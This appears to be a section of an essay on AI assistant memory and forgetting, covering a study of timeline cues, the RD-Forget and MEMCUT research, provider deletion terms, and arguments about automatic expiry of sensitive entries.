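An agent that mentions a fact with its date relies on people to take the date into account. Novotny and Spiekermann tested whether people do this by asking 335 participants, nearly all of them students, to choose one of four designers to build a university app. Each designer had eight reviews from 2010 to 2014, averaging about 4.1 stars, but the bad reviews came at different times. Without the 2010 reviews, which the researchers counted as obsolete, the averages ranged from 3.86 to 4.87. They scored each choice by the chosen designer's average without the obsolete reviews, so a higher score meant that the participant had given those reviews less weight.

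Every participant could see the date of each review in text. Some also saw the reviews in order of time, and some saw them as dots on a graphical timeline:

| What participants saw besides the dates | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visual time cue (three versions) | 4.39 to 4.43 |
| Newest reviews first | 4.53 |
| Newest first, with a timeline | 4.76 |
| Oldest first, with a timeline | 4.66 |

Choosing at random would have averaged about 4.37, so dates in text alone made almost no difference. The timeline had a statistically significant effect, but putting the newest reviews first did not.

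The experiment may not show that people disregarded the old reviews. The designer with the best recent record had two bad reviews in 2010 and good ones since. Someone who noticed this on the timeline and admired the improvement would get the highest score while using the old reviews. Participants who saw time cues reported paying more attention to how each designer's reputation had developed. The result supports the "preserve but evaluate" policy that Westin and Baker described, since an old failure harmed a designer less when people could see how long ago it was.

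Novotny and Spiekermann prefer timelines to deletion because designers who could delete reviews could make themselves look better than they were, and clients would lose their say. These reasons hardly apply to a private assistant, whose user isn't trying to impress it. Their work still suggests that a small date beside a memory may not be enough. A company could arrange a page of stored memories along a timeline, and an assistant can put the date into the sentence when it replies, as in "you were allergic to penicillin in 2026, so check before you take it".

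### Keeping a fact but not using it

Setting an entry aside means keeping it in storage but not using it by default. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system, RD-Forget, that does this for facts that have changed. It keeps every original observation in an archive. To answer a question, a language model reads the archive and picks out the relevant facts, and the software sorts them by subject and relation, such as a person's employer. RD-Forget leaves out any fact that a newer one of the same kind has replaced, unless the question is about the past. For example, it uses only the new job to answer "Where does she work?" but can use the old one to answer "Where did she work before?"

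Sorting by relation prevents an update from removing too much. A new employer replaces the old one but not the entry giving the new employer's city, even if that entry is older. In another of Li and Li's examples, a user who wants to learn Python rejects one course, and the system drops the course but keeps the wish to learn.

RD-Forget was more accurate than two other memory systems on all three of its main test sets with all four models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it answered 93.6% of questions about updated facts correctly. When the researchers left replaced facts active, accuracy fell to 60.3%. When they barred replaced facts from every answer, it fell by 2.6 to 9 points, depending on the test set. On two of the test sets, the grader was a model from the same family as the one answering, so those scores may be too high. The third was graded by a fixed rule and showed the same pattern.

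RD-Forget sets a fact aside only when another fact has replaced it, and nothing will replace "the user drank heavily in 2025". A similar system could set that entry aside based on its permitted uses and bring it back when the user raises the subject. This would be safer than only instructing the model to ignore the entry. With Reconsider, the model that writes the answer still receives everything it is supposed to ignore, and Guo and colleagues say that reliable exclusion would require removing the forbidden content before that model runs. RD-Forget already has such a step, though another model reads the whole archive first. The archive keeps every entry, so this design doesn't help a person who doesn't want the company to hold the information at all.

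### What survives deletion

Deletion is the only one of the five responses that stops the agent from storing an entry, but other records may still reveal the fact. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *MEMCUT*. They invented 456 secrets and hid them in 15 fictional message histories, which average nearly 3,000 messages and each cover one to three months. At least one message states each secret outright, and about eight others give indirect evidence for it. No single one of these indirect messages is enough to work out the secret, but several combinations of them are.

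In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Other messages still reveal this when combined, because they record the contract, the firm's owner, a dinner the owner attended with a spouse, and the spouse's job.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four models, and measured recovery in two ways. They asked about the secret through the system's normal search, and they also gave the model all the surviving evidence directly:

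| After deleting | Recovered through normal search | Recovered from surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The statement of the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The gap between the columns makes asking the assistant an unreliable test of deletion. The assistant may fail to answer because its search missed evidence that is still stored. A differently worded question could retrieve that evidence, and someone with access to the whole store could find it.

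Secrets remained recoverable mainly because the search missed much of the evidence. It looked for messages resembling the deletion request, so its 20 candidates contained only about half the evidence, alongside harmless messages that used similar words. Widening the search to 60 candidates while still deleting only ten reduced recovery by a further 12 to 24 percentage points in the three systems tested. If the system had found the right items, breaking every route to a secret would have taken three deletions on average and never more than five. Summaries weren't the main cause, because the researchers deleted everything the system had derived from each deleted message, and a store that kept only original messages still allowed recovery of 41–46% of secrets after the ten extra deletions.

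These figures describe secrets that the researchers designed to leave a trail, and nobody knows how many real secrets do. The researchers also gave the model exactly the relevant evidence, which made the secrets easier to recover than they would be for a curious colleague. Still, the bad year probably leaves a trail beyond the recipes without wine, such as a weekly support meeting in the calendar and a question about sleeping badly after giving up alcohol. The assistant could remove that trail only by forgetting things the user wants it to know.

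### What providers delete

Providers' own terms add a more ordinary difficulty, because one fact can be in several places:

| Product | What the user has to delete | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The saved memory, the chat and every other source | Logs of deleted memories, for up to 30 days |
| Claude | The memory entry and the conversation, separately | Deleted conversations in back-end systems, for up to 30 days |
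| Gemini | The chat | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

For ChatGPT, the other sources include the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps, according to OpenAI. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may make new memories from them if the user turns it on again. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or needs them longer for security or legal reasons. Files that the user saved separately remain after the chat is deleted.

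Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted Claude conversations. A user can also permanently delete every memory entry at once by resetting Claude's memory.

Of the three, only Google deletes ordinary chats by default as they age. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets the period at 18 months, but users can change it to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Reviewed chats last longer because Google has disconnected them from the user's account, so deleting the originals doesn't affect them. If a user deletes an email that Gemini has used, Gemini's answers may take days to change.

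None of these terms includes a promise to find other messages that would let someone work out a deleted fact. Users who exercise the legal right to erasure have the same problem, because they have to know what to ask to have erased.

### Automatic expiry or user control

A single retention period can't suit both a passing mood and a penicillin allergy. Google's 18 months is about 78 times the one week that the participant thought was enough for a passing mood, but it would be too short for an allergy that the user mentioned once. The user could save the allergy as an instruction, which Gemini keeps until they delete it, but only if they think to. Shortening the period makes the user lose more help, as with FENCE's 24-hour default.

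By default, Claude avoids the timing problem by not storing health information. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* acknowledges the drawback, noting that a user who turns on sensitive topics can have Claude remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. But one switch covers the whole category, so a man who turns it on for his penicillin allergy will probably have his bad year stored too, and has to delete that entry himself.

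Controlling what a system remembers takes users time and effort. The ChatGPT users with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 entries each. At ten seconds an entry, reviewing them would take a little over five minutes, a small burden once a year. Connected email, files and full chat histories take far longer to review, and a summary that the system keeps rewriting has no fixed entries to review. Users also have to reread what is stored, and even checking that something is gone can bring it back to mind, as when a woman searches her memory page for any remaining mention of her panic attack.

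The main objection to automatic expiry is that it is paternalistic. An adult who wants a record of the worst year of his life shouldn't lose it because a company thinks he would be better off without it. This objection is strong when users can't change the expiry, but weaker when expiry is only a default, because keeping everything forever is also a default that a company chose, and it benefits the company as well as the user. Still, most people never change a default, so it should do as little irreversible damage as possible.

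That is a reason to let the permissions expire one at a time. If the user hasn't raised a painful subject for six months, an assistant could stop mentioning the entry but keep using it. After several more years without any use for the entry, the assistant could set it aside, and the user could still find it on his memory page. Mistakes at these stages are easy to fix, because he can restore the entry by asking about it. Deletion should come last and usually at his request, except for trivial facts such as a passing mood, whose loss would matter very little. Safety information such as the allergy should stay in use until he or a doctor corrects it. He should be able to change any of these periods, and a ban on mentioning something should take effect at once.

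Under this schedule, the company keeps sensitive entries for years, during which a security breach could expose them. Someone who worries more about a breach than about losing help should be able to choose deletion at every stage.

It also shouldn't apply to facts about other people. The friend whose diagnosis the user mentioned while choosing a present can't see or change what the assistant has stored. Automatic deletion isn't paternalistic toward the friend, because it doesn't override any choice the friend has made. The assistant should delete the diagnosis once the user has bought the present, unless the user still needs it, for example to drive the friend to appointments.
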